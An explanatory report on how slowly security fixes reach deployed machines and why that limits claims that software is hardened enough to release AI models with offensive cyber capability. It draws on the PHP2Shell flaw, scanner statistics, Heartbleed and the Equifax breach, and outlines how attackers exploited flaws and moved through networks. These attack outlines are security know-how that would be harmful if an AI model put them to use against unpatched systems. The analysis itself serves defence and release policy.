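# Slow patching and unpatchable systems as limits on cyber readiness for AI release

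## How software gets fixed, and what "hardened enough to release" claims

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. The maker usually responds with a patch, or fix, which changes the software to remove the error. A patch protects a machine only once it is installed and running there, which can be months after the maker ships (publishes) it. This delay is called the patch lag. It may be a day or two on a phone that updates itself, while an old security camera may never be patched.

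The lag in patching now affects decisions about when to release AI models. Language models have become good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them, so developers have to decide when and in what form to release these models to the public. One option is to wait until defenders have hardened the software that such a model could attack. That is harder to confirm than it sounds, because many people have to act on a flaw before a machine is safe from it.

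### From discovery to a shipped fix

CERT/CC is a US centre that relays reports between the people who find software flaws and the companies that must repair them. Its guide, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, splits the work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation (ideally a tested patch), public awareness, and deployment. In the guide's table of roles, finders, makers and coordinators share most of the early work, but only the deployer, meaning whoever runs the software, has a task in the deployment phase, which is to apply the fix.

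A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind around 70% of websites, went through these phases in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, a PHP process that ran out of memory jumped to its clean-up routine even when it was halfway through building a piece of data, and the clean-up code then treated the unfinished data as complete. An attacker could use a carefully crafted web request to exploit this and run commands on the server. This flaw and a second one, which researchers together nicknamed PHP2Shell, came from errors that had been in the code for decades. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company Wiz said that the chain of steps was at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that frontier AI models had lowered that barrier. They reported what they found, but someone who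 intends to use or sell a flaw doesn't tell the software's maker, so the repair process never starts.

Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software before attackers do, describes how Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a detailed report for the maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project). Reports can pile up at this point. Maintainers also receive many poor AI-written bug reports, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

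The report goes to the maker in private. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, the finder withholds the details for a fixed period and then publishes them, which gives the maker time to write a fix and a reason not to delay. The usual period has been 90 days. From 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-hunters, followed a "90 + 30" rule that gave the maker 90 days to repair the flaw and users 30 more to install the repair. The team abandoned this rule in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. If a maker ships a fix on day 89, users now have one day to install it before the details appear, instead of about a month.

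Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. It sets a deadline of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both organisations give the same reason: if one AI model can find a flaw, another probably will too, so keeping it secret gives less time to fix it than before. For software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure, Anthropic will negotiate a date with the maker.

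Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. Makers told Project Zero that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that staff would rush to fix bugs with deadlines even when worse ones were waiting. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would burn out and give up.

The PHP case gives his worry some support, because the fix stalled with the software's maintainers. They had known of the memory problem for two years. According to the PHP Foundation's post-mortem, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, they were not concerned about it at first, and then went back and forth over how to repair it without breaking other people's extensions. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

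Even a finished fix may take time to reach users, because most products contain other companies' code. When a chip company fixes its driver, it sends the fix to phone makers, and each must build it into its own update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, named this delay the "upstream patch gap" and reported that it significantly lengthens the life of a flaw. Most administrators get PHP from Linux distributions, which are packaged operating systems, and the suppliers of these distributions received the PHP patches before the public did. One volunteer-run repository had nothing ready on the day of the public release.

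### What a published fix gives away

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that has no fix yet. An n-day attack exploits a publicly known flaw on machines that still lack the fix, where *n* is the number of days since the flaw became public.

A published fix helps attackers develop n-day attacks because comparing the program before and after the patch shows which instructions changed, and therefore where the error was. This takes a few minutes of reading for open-source software, but with closed software the attacker must first reconstruct the logic from the compiled program, which used to require scarce skill and a lot of time. The maker cannot avoid this, since withholding the fix would leave every user exposed.

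Silvanovich argues that language models have shortened this work so much that zero time between patch and exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". She concludes that the old 30-day grace period had become harmful because it gave users a false sense that the details were still secret. Anthropic will still wait after a patch appears before sharing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45.

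PHP2Shell went from zero-day to n-day within one week. Pentest-Tools.com's guide *PHP2Shell* (2026) recounts that details leaked on a public forum on 20 October 2026, two days before the agreed date, and that the PHP team brought its release forward to 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, before both the leak and the fix, and reports mass activity shortly after the patches came out.

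In an analysis dated 23 October and reported in MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, however, the security company CrowdStrike had seen probing and failed attacks but no successful ones. It said this was because an attacker must adapt the public exploit code to the target's PHP version, application and supporting software. Locating a flaw takes less time than building an attack that works reliably on someone's server, so "zero" is best read as a planning assumption.

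### From a shipped fix to a protected machine

An organisation with thousands of machines cannot install everything at once, so it ranks. Three public labels help it do so.

Most flaws first receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a unique identifier such as CVE-2026-109618 for the PHP memory error. The US non-profit MITRE or one of its designated partners assigns the number, often before the flaw is public. Severity scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) run from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter, 2026) found that 12.8% of the 245,456 CVE records from 2009 to 2024 reached that level. The scores are less exact than they look. PHP's own security team gave the two flaws 9.2 under one version of the scoring system, while the US National Vulnerability Database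 gave them 9.8 under an older one. A score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Silvanovich points out that severity affects the harm to users but has no bearing on whether attackers will find the flaw.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue fills part of that gap. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are using it. Federal civilian agencies must act on listed flaws. Under a 2026 directive, they set priorities by how exposed the machine is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* describes a flaw with the maximum score of 10.0 that agencies had three days to repair on publicly exposed systems. They also had three days to repair the PHP flaws, but CISA listed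 those only on 26 October, nine days after the first attempts that Arghire reports. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using it.

The fix then has to be installed, either automatically or manually. With automatic updating, the maker or the organisation's own management system sends out the fix, and the machine applies it without anyone having to decide each time. With manual updating, an administrator or owner has to learn of the fix, obtain it and run it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) argue in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, the US standards institute's handbook on the subject, that automation is the only way to keep up with the volume of fixes. Testing a fix before installing it reduces the risk that a faulty patch will halt an organisation's operations, but it also gives attackers more time.

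The handbook lists many other reasons for delay. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, or update other software that interacts with the patched program. In regulated sectors the manufacturer may have to test and certify the change, and a customer who installs the patch without the manufacturer may void the warranty. Routine patches are the easiest to postpone, but postponing them slows the response to the next emergency, because a new patch may depend on all the earlier ones.

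The last step, which is easy to skip, is to check that the fix took effect. A server that loaded PHP before the update keeps running the old code until someone restarts it. Linux suppliers often add a fix to an older release without changing its version number, so an administrator who checks only the number may mistake a repaired server for a vulnerable one. A fix can also be undone later. Souppaya and Scarfone give the examples of restoring a backup that contains the unpatched software and resetting a device to its factory state. A patch also does not remove an intruder who got in earlier, so CISA's directive has agencies look for signs of compromise in certain cases.

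### Two readings of "hardened"

The readiness claim is that defences are now good enough for a developer to release a model with strong offensive cyber capability. People who make it may have either of two situations in mind.

The claim that software is "hardened enough to release" can mean two things. *Corrected code* means that software makers have found the flaws the model could find and removed them from the versions they currently ship. *Protected machines* means that the servers, phones, routers and industrial controllers people use have those fixes installed, or sit behind some other barrier that stops the attack. A count of flaws reported and patches published is evidence about corrected code, but showing that machines are protected requires examining installations, most of which belong to people the maker doesn't know. Protecting machines usually requires corrected code, since there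 must be a fix to install. But attackers break into machines, so a release decision based on safety has to depend on the state of the machines.

PHP on the evening of 21 October 2026 shows that software can be fixed while servers running it remain exposed. The maintainers had corrected both flaws in all four branches of the language that they still supported, so anyone who downloaded current PHP got code without them. But every server whose administrator had not yet acted was still vulnerable, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was urging organisations to consider taking offline whatever they could not fix right away.

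PHP 8.1 and all older versions had passed end of life, the point after which a maker stops issuing security fixes. The team still published source-code fixes for three of those branches, for people able to build PHP themselves, but nothing for the rest. Tom's Hardware reported that 73% of PHP installations online were running end-of-life versions. The figure needs some caution because the article counts 8.1 as maintained and the PHP project does not, but few would dispute that the share is large.

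PHP also runs the control pages of many cameras, routers and storage devices. *PHP2Shell* (Knake, 2026) explains that the owners of these devices cannot patch PHP themselves and must wait for the manufacturer. "So many embedded installations out there that will never be patched," the forensics expert Hal Pomeranz said that day. The network company Cloudflare had begun to filter out the known forms of the attack for its customers, which partly protected some unpatched websites but not cameras on home connections.

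The gap between corrected code and protected machines matters for any release, but it matters more for open weights, which are model parameters that anyone may download, run and modify. If a developer keeps its model behind an interface and learns after release that machines were less protected than it had believed, it can refuse more kinds of request, limit access to vetted users, or switch the model off. This doesn't undo earlier attacks, but it prevents the model from being used for more. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this because it cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can keep using it against an abandoned server or a forgotten camera for as long as the device stays online, and can use it on each new patch that any maker publishes. Evidence of corrected code might therefore support a cautious release through an interface, but for open weights the developer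 would need evidence about the machines in use, including those that nobody will update.

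## How quickly fixes reach deployed systems

The available evidence about machines in use comes mostly from companies that sell vulnerability scanners. A scanner records which of a customer's laptops, servers and network equipment run vulnerable software, and later scans show which have installed the fix. Several analyses of these records from 2026 all found that companies leave dangerous flaws open for weeks or months, but the typical delay is 9 days in one, 43 in another and 87 in a third.

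### Survival curves and unfinished cases

Analysts describe such delays with survival curves, a method borrowed from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive over time. For patching, they take every installation that is vulnerable on a starting date and plot the share that still lacks the fix on each later day. A steep fall means quick patching. If the curve flattens before it reaches zero, the remaining installations form the long tail.

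The method is useful because some systems are always still unpatched when the data is collected. Suppose a company has ten vulnerable servers and, by day 100, has patched seven of them, after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 30 and 60 days. Those seven took 17 days on average. The average for all ten must be at least 42 days, but the exact figure depends on when the company patches the other three, if it ever does.

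Statisticians call these three cases censored because the observer knows that each lasted at least 100 days but not when it will end. Leaving them out makes patching look faster than it is, and the error grows as more machines go unpatched. Treating them as ending on day 100 is also wrong. The standard method counts a censored case as open until the last day anyone observed it, then drops it from the calculation.

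The half-life of a vulnerability is the time it takes to halve the share of installations that are still vulnerable. It stays constant if people fix the same fraction of the remaining installations each day. With a half-life of 10 days, 50% would still be vulnerable after 10 days, 25% after 20 and 12.5% after 30.

### What companies fixed in 2025

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the US telecoms company's yearly study of security breaches, uses data from almost a hundred contributors. It found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Verizon's report also found that vulnerabilities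 had become the most common way into a victim's network for the first time, at 31% of breaches.

Verizon appears to count a flaw as fully remediated only once an organisation has removed it from every affected machine, so a company that patched 990 of its 1,000 laptops would not meet the standard. Such a strict standard makes sense if an intruder needs only one exposed machine, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how many machines were exposed.

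Measuring how quickly fixes reach deployed systems requires data on individual machines. Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, supplied Verizon with part of its data and published a longer analysis as an appendix to *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. The analysis covers about a billion records from four yearly cycles, each running from November to October. Each record is an instance of one KEV flaw on one machine, so a single flaw on 5,000 laptops counts as 5,000 instances. Time is measured from the day CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue.

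In the cycle that ended in October 2025, 68.1% of instances were still open after a week, 35.0% after four weeks, 20.6% after 91 days, 13.4% after 182 days and 9.0% after 364 days. That 9.0% was about 47 million instances, and few people were still working on them, since the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points over the final 84 days. Qualys attributes this to old systems, unclear ownership, a lack of automated deployment, and rules about when a critical system may go offline.

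The main part of the same publication reports that 11.9% were still open at day 90 in calendar year 2025, compared with 20.6% at day 91 in the appendix. The two reporting years start only two months apart, which can hardly explain a gap of almost nine points. The gap probably arises because the main part covers only instances that were eventually closed. Removing the 47.1 million instances that were still open from the appendix's data lowers its figure to about 13%.

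### Why 2025 was worse than 2024

Companies did better at every point on the curve in the previous cycle, when 27.0% of instances were open at day 28 and 5.1% at day 364. Qualys blames the workload. Its count of KEV instances rose from 68.7 million in the first cycle to 527.3 million in the fourth, while the number of organisations grew only modestly. The first figure comes from the year CISA launched the catalogue, so some of the growth reflects flaws being added to a new list. Verizon's data show a smaller rise. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

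Qualys also claims that patching did not slow down. It cites closed instances, for which the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days and the average fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. But these figures exclude instances that were still open at the end of the cycle, whose share grew from 3.6% to 8.9%. The average may have fallen only because the slowest cases were not yet closed. A better test is the share of all instances still open a week after the scanner first detected them. That share rose from 58.3% to 60.2%, so first-week speed held up fairly well but did not improve.

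When the count starts at the KEV listing instead, the share of instances still open after a week rose by 8.1 points. About 5.4 of those points were already there on day 0, because companies had fixed a smaller share of instances by the time CISA listed the flaw. Companies may have started patching later than before, or CISA may have listed flaws sooner, which would raise the share still open at listing even if companies patched just as quickly.

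Sources also disagree about whether the workload is unmanageable. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports an objection from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. FIRST found that only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 either appear in the KEV catalogue or have a predicted chance of exploitation above 10%, and that the number companies urgently need to fix has stayed almost flat. Atkinson, chief information security officer of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, largely accepts this and concludes that the scarce resource is the ability to tell which flaws matter. FIRST and Qualys can both be right, because FIRST counts each flaw once, while Qualys counts it once for every machine it affects.

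Tenable, another scanner company, found a much larger unfixed share. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines still had KEV flaws, with development tools the worst. The gap between this result and the 9% unfixed share may come partly from Tenable averaging within each category, which gives development tools the same weight as far more widely used software. The most widely used software dominates a pooled count like Qualys's, and companies tend to patch that software fastest.

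The data behind these 2025 figures end in October, before the recent surge in AI-found flaws began, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The figures show how companies coped with a smaller workload than they have now.

### How 9, 43 and 87 days can all be medians

The credit-rating agency Moody's reported the longest of the three delays. Its report of 19 October 2026, as summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, gives a median of 87 days to patch a known exploited flaw and 107 days to patch a flaw with no sign of exploitation. Moody's used data that the security-ratings company Bitsight had gathered by February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

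Part of the difference between 9 days and 87 comes from when each count starts. Qualys gets 9 days by counting from when its scanner first detects the flaw on a machine. Counting from the KEV listing gives a median of 13 days for the same closed instances. Moody's appears to count from public disclosure, which can be much earlier. For example, attackers first used a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software 71 days after its disclosure, so a count from the KEV listing would have left out those ten weeks.

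The 13-day median covers only instances that were eventually fixed. The survival curve, which also includes unfixed instances, falls to 50% at roughly day 17, estimated from the published points on either side. Moody's 87-day figure seems to include unfixed cases too, since it is the point at which half the flaws remain open.

Verizon's 43-day median differs from Qualys's figure mainly in what it measures. Qualys measures the time to patch each machine, whereas Verizon appears to measure the time until an organisation has patched its last machine. Suppose a company has 20 affected machines, and each receives its fix independently with a half-life of 9 days. The chance that all 20 have the fix by day t is (1 − 2^(−t/9))^20, which reaches one half at about day 44. In practice, one administrator often patches many machines at once, so they are not independent and the closeness to 43 is partly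 luck. Still, the example shows that a 9-day median per machine and a 43-day median per organisation can describe the same company.

Verizon's 43-day median must also leave out most unfinished cases. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, fewer than half of all cases can have been fixed within 43 days.

| Median | Clock starts at | One case is | Unfixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 9 days | first detection on the machine | one flaw on one machine | left out |
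| Qualys, 13 days | KEV listing | one flaw on one machine | left out |
| Qualys, about 17 days (read off the curve) | KEV listing | one flaw on one machine | included |
| Verizon, 43 days | first detection | one flaw across an organisation | apparently left out |
| Moody's, 87 days | public disclosure | probably one flaw at one organisation | apparently included |

Bitsight and Qualys may also have measured different kinds of machine. Bitsight usually scans the systems that organisations expose to the internet. If it did so here, its data would include few of the office laptops that make up much of Qualys's data.

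Veracode's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Reveals About the State of Application Security* describes a still longer delay in Verizon's report, where organisations needed six to seven months to correct half of the flaws in code they had written themselves. This delay comes earlier, while developers are still producing the fix.

None of these medians exactly measures patch lag. A KEV listing, for example, may come before the patch or months after it. The most useful figure for deciding whether to release a model would be the share of all affected machines still unpatched a given number of days after the vendor released the fix. Qualys's curve comes closest, which raises the questions of how regular it is and whether it could support forecasts.

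### A simple model of the curve

The simplest model with a long tail has two groups of installations. Nobody ever fixes the first group, which makes up a share p of the total. Owners fix the second group at a steady rate with half-life h. The share still open after t days is then

S(t) = p + (1 − p) · 2^(−t/h)

Two published values determine the permanent tail, p, and the half-life. Taking the 9.0% still open at day 364 as permanent gives p = 0.09. At day 28 the open fraction is 0.35. Subtracting the tail leaves 0.26 that will eventually be fixed, down from 0.91 at the start, a factor of 3.5. That is about 1.81 halvings in 28 days, or a half-life of about 15.5 days.

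The model predicts the other published values poorly. It puts 76% of instances open at day 7, when the true figure was 68%, and about 11% at day 91, when the true figure was almost 21%. Anyone who planned with this model would have expected about half as many open instances after three months as there were. Ten percentage points of Qualys's total is more than 50 million instances.

The error at day 7 arises largely because the model assumes that every instance is open on day 0, when companies had already fixed about 14% by then, mostly before the KEV listing. If the curve starts at 85.8% instead of 100%, the half-life becomes about 18 days and the model gives 67.6% at day 7, very close to the published value. The later values hardly change.

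| Day after KEV listing | Published | Simple model | Model with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| 7 | 68.1% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 28 (used for the fit) | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 364 (used for the fit) | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The assumption that all fixable machines have the same half-life is still wrong. Excluding the 9% tail, the half-life on the published curve is about 18 days in the first four weeks, 54 days between day 28 and day 91, and 65 days between day 91 and day 182. The half-life can lengthen without anyone patching more slowly than before, because machines that receive fixes quickly drop out of the curve first, leaving mostly slow ones after a month.

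Qualys provides some direct evidence that fixes reach some kinds of systems much faster than others. It examined 52 flaws from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue for which it knew when attacks had begun, a sample that leans towards well-known flaws. Flaws in laptop and desktop software had median closing times of under 14 days. The median was 116 days for a flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic, and 232 for one in IOS XE, which runs on Cisco's network equipment.

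The 9% tail is uncertain too. CISA listed some of the flaws late in the cycle, so Qualys cannot have watched them for a full year. Qualys thinks this makes the tail look slightly smaller than it is, but its own counts suggest the error could go the other way. It has 47.3 million instances open at day 364 and 47.1 million open when observation ended. One would expect such close figures if Qualys had treated recently listed flaws as open up to day 364, although owners will have fixed some of them since. It is safer to read the 9% as the share still open when Qualys stopped looking than as the share that will never be fixed.

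The area under the curve gives the average time an instance was exposed. Qualys multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays open and calls the result "Risk Mass". Joining its published points with straight lines gives roughly 70 days of exposure per instance over the first year. About three quarters of that comes after day 28, by which time companies have closed 65% of instances, so a company that judges itself by its first month overlooks most of its exposure.

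### Where updates install themselves

The evidence so far looks bleak, but it comes from companies and covers a mixture of machines that people manage in very different ways. Browsers and many phones update themselves. Once a cloud provider has updated all of its servers, every customer has the fix, and there are no separate owners who might install it late.

On laptops and desktops, companies closed half of the instances of a flaw within 14 days, even for flaws that affected more than 12 million machines. Qualys credits the automated patching systems that exist for these computers. In its sample, the Cisco flaw took more than 16 times as long.

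Automation shortens the wait for fixes, but some machines still go unpatched for a long time. Companies fixed half the instances of SpoolFool, a flaw in the Windows print service, within 13 days, but the average was 62 days because a minority of machines took much longer. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, remote laptops, and equipment that the IT department doesn't know about. Fixes can also be slow to reach ordinary Windows PCs when a program does not update itself, as with the file-compression program WinRAR. After a serious flaw in WinRAR was disclosed in 2023, organisations took 137 days on average to deal with it, and around 15% of the vulnerable systems were still unpatched a year later.

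Older research also found slow patching on desktop computers. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. Programs with automatic updating had significantly shorter median patch times. But when an exploit appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers that already had the fix was at most 14%. The study also found that several programs often contained the same flawed code, so a computer with one program patched could still be attacked through another.

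Qualys's data don't cover phones and browsers at home, which probably get fixes faster than its curve shows. The data also leave out most home routers and cameras. Some of these will never receive a fix, and the curve is far too optimistic for them. Within companies, the data count only machines on the scanner's list.

People can also patch quickly by hand when a flaw is alarming enough. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of the world's web servers. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. Durumeric and colleagues (2014) scanned the web repeatedly to track repairs. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, they estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, and that 11% were still vulnerable two days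 after the disclosure. Administrators had therefore repaired between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites in two days, mostly without automatic updates.

Patching nearly stopped after about two weeks. Almost two months after the disclosure, 3% of these sites were still vulnerable, which was between 5% and 13% of those vulnerable at the start. Even a fast response to one of the most publicised flaws in history left about the same share unpatched as Qualys found in 2025, although the two studies cover different periods and machines.

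### A "speed of light" for patching?

Verizon has suggested that companies may be unable to patch faster. According to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the report's team thinks the data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for remediation, a limit on how fast any process with human review and approval can be. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, was more definite when he presented it. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes him as saying "We have reached the speed of light" and reports that he called it impossible to patch faster.

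The main evidence is that the share of vulnerability instances still open seven days after detection changed little across the four cycles, at 62.1%, 63.5%, 58.3% and 60.2%. Qualys calls this a physical constraint because three years of new tools and government mandates barely changed the share.

Companies closed a steady share of instances in the first week, which looks more like the result of a timetable than of exhausted capacity. The workload grew almost eightfold over those years. If companies closed about 40% of it in the first week both times, they closed around 26 million instances that quickly in the first cycle and 210 million in the fourth. Teams at the limit of their capacity would have closed a shrinking share. Under a timetable, a company would test a patch for some days, wait for the monthly maintenance window, then update thousands of machines together, so adding machines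 would hardly slow the process. The company could shorten the timetable, but it would have less time to catch a faulty patch.

Heartbleed is even stronger evidence against a fixed limit. In 2014, administrators repaired at least half of the vulnerable popular sites within two days, so closing 40% of instances in a week is not the fastest that people can install a single urgent fix. But Heartbleed was exceptional because administrators had only one flaw to deal with, the repair was well understood, and the whole industry was watching. They could not have kept up that pace for all 16 of the KEV flaws that the median organisation now faces in a year, let alone for the thousands of others. There may well be a limit on how many emergencies a company can handle in a year.

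Differences between kinds of machine are also evidence against a single limit on patching speed. A pooled figure of 40% fixed in the first week averages laptops that update automatically with servers that someone has to take offline first. The figure depends on the mix of machines in the sample, so it would rise if companies moved more of their work to self-updating systems, even if no team patched faster.

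Qualys's report concludes that human-speed patching has failed and that companies need automated remediation through a "Risk Operations Center", which Qualys has a commercial interest in promoting because its own products provide it. This is no reason to doubt the counts, and the evidence from laptops does support automation where a safe update channel exists. But Qualys doesn't compare similar companies with and without such a system, and its fast results come from the computers that are easiest to update. Its data don't show that a Cisco router or a backup server could safely be patched as quickly. Pinto uses the same numbers to advise companies to limit what an attacker can reach, for instance by dividing up their networks, which would help with machines that miss the fix.

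The pooled curve alone is therefore a poor guide for a developer deciding how long to wait to release a model after a batch of fixes ships. A few weeks might be enough to protect most browsers if the model can attack them, but if it can attack network equipment, the 232-day median for the Cisco flaw suggests that protecting even half the machines would take more than seven months.

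## How an available fix is missed: Equifax and Log4Shell

Scanners can detect a missing fix but not why nobody installed it. Investigators have worked out the reasons in detail for two well-known flaws, both in free, open-source components that companies build into their own software. In 2017 the US credit bureau Equifax left the first flaw unpatched in one of its own web applications for almost five months after a fix came out. The second, Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. Equifax could have installed its fix without waiting for anyone, but many organisations exposed to Log4Shell had to wait for the makers of the products they used to update them.

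### How Equifax missed the fix

Equifax collects people's credit histories and sells them to lenders. In 2017, its online portal for uploading documents to dispute credit records ran on Apache Struts, a widely used framework for building web applications. In early March that year, the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Struts, released a fix for a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the server. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.

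*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes what happened next. GAO relied mostly on Equifax's documents and on interviews with its officials, and did not test the company's security itself.

On 8 March the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, sent out a notice about the flaw. The next day Equifax's security staff emailed it to more than 400 employees. According to the chief executive's later account, published by PBS, the email asked whoever was responsible for a Struts installation to upgrade it, and the security department required the upgrade within 48 hours.

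The email did not reach the lead developer who knew that the portal used Struts, because the recipient list was out of date. A senior manager above the developer received it but didn't forward it. The developer had not subscribed to Apache's security announcements either. Only one of the about 400 recipients replied, an employee in Spain who wanted to confirm that his office's two versions of Struts were safe. Those versions did not have this flaw, but they were so old that Apache no longer supported them, and they had other known, unfixed flaws.

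Equifax could have found the portal without the developer's help if it had kept a complete asset inventory. An asset inventory lists an organisation's hardware and software, ideally with each component's version and the person who looks after it. An internal audit in 2015 warned that Equifax had no such list. The audit also found more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities of medium severity or worse, many over 90 days old, and an "honor system" in which nobody tracked whether staff had installed patches. Managers promised a full inventory by the end of June 2017, but Equifax still didn't have one when it discovered the breach a month later.

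The security department had a second chance to find the portal on 15 March, when it scanned the company's systems for the flaw. That scan and all later ones missed it. A scanner checks only the addresses and file locations it is configured to check, so it can overlook a component in an unexpected place. Equifax's procedure made the error worse, because the security team took a clean scan to mean that someone had installed the patch or that the flaw had never been there, and took no further action.

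Staff also discussed the flaw at a monthly threat meeting. The March slides listed the affected versions of Struts and explained how to upgrade. The April slides mentioned Struts but left out the instructions, and by July the slides did not mention it at all. Equifax did not carry items over from one month's slides to the next, even if nobody had fixed them.

### The intrusion

Unidentified people found the vulnerable portal on 10 March, two days after the government notice. They exploited the flaw with a ready-made program and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data. GAO treats the theft that began on 13 May as a separate incident.

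The May attackers searched the systems connected to the portal and found usernames and passwords that Equifax had not encrypted. These credentials let them get from the portal's three databases into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small batches over encrypted connections, so that the transfers looked like ordinary web traffic.

Equifax had a device to catch such transfers by decrypting traffic and inspecting it for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to do this, but the certificate had expired before the attackers arrived, so the device let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. GAO dates the expiry to about 10 months before the breach, while Equifax has also given a date of November 2016, about six months before.

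The expired certificate probably also weakened another defence. On 14 March Equifax added rules to its intrusion-prevention systems that blocked a significant number of attacks on Struts the same day. Such rules match the text of an attack, so they cannot stop one inside traffic the system cannot read.

On 29 July, staff replaced the portal's certificate in a batch of 74 and immediately saw suspicious traffic. They took the portal offline the next day.

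| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 March | US-CERT sends out a notice about the Struts flaw |
| 9 March | Equifax emails the notice to an outdated list |
| 10 March | Outsiders find the portal and run commands on it |
| 14 March | Equifax adds rules to block attacks on Struts |
| 15 March | A scan fails to find the flaw on the portal |
| 13 May | Attackers enter through the portal and start to search for data |
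| 29 July | Equifax renews the certificate and sees the intrusion |
| 30 July | Equifax takes the portal offline |
| Early August | Equifax installs the fix |
| 7 September | Equifax announces the breach |

The attackers obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere. The information included names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers, which a victim cannot easily change. In March 2018 Equifax identified another 2.4 million people whose names and partial driving-licence details the attackers had taken.

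### Which step would have broken the chain?

The breach was "entirely preventable", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which announced the results of a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff. That is a fair judgement, but some of the missing precautions would have reduced the theft without keeping the intruders out of the portal. With a valid certificate, Equifax would probably have noticed them sooner. Separating its databases from one another might have confined them to the three that the portal used.

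Installing the Struts fix on the portal before 13 May would have prevented the theft. The theft began 66 days after the government notice, so Equifax could have installed the fix two months after its own 48-hour deadline and still been in time. The simplest way to get the fix installed was to get the alert to the lead developer, by adding one name to a mailing list or forwarding one email.

This assumes the developer would have acted on the email. Updating Struts can take a lot of manual work because the owner may have to rebuild and test the application, but two months was probably enough. An inventory would have been a better safeguard than the email because it wouldn't have depended on one manager's attention. Someone could have looked up Struts in the inventory, found the portal and its owner, and kept the case open until the owner confirmed the repair.

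Even prompt patching might not have stopped the intruders who got in on 10 March, about a day after the internal email, and they could have left a hidden way back in. The House Oversight Committee's full report (2018) records that Equifax found several vulnerabilities besides the Struts flaw in the portal's code on 30 July. An attacker who could find new flaws quickly, as AI models increasingly can, might have used one of those instead.

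Equifax would have looked well prepared if judged by its procedures. It had received a government warning within days of the fix, its policy was to install critical patches within 48 hours, and it had between 180 and 190 security staff, regular scans and a system for blocking attacks. A survey of such measures would have missed the unpatched portal. Evidence for a readiness claim would therefore have to come from checking machines, including those that the company's own list may leave out.

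### Log4Shell and other people's software

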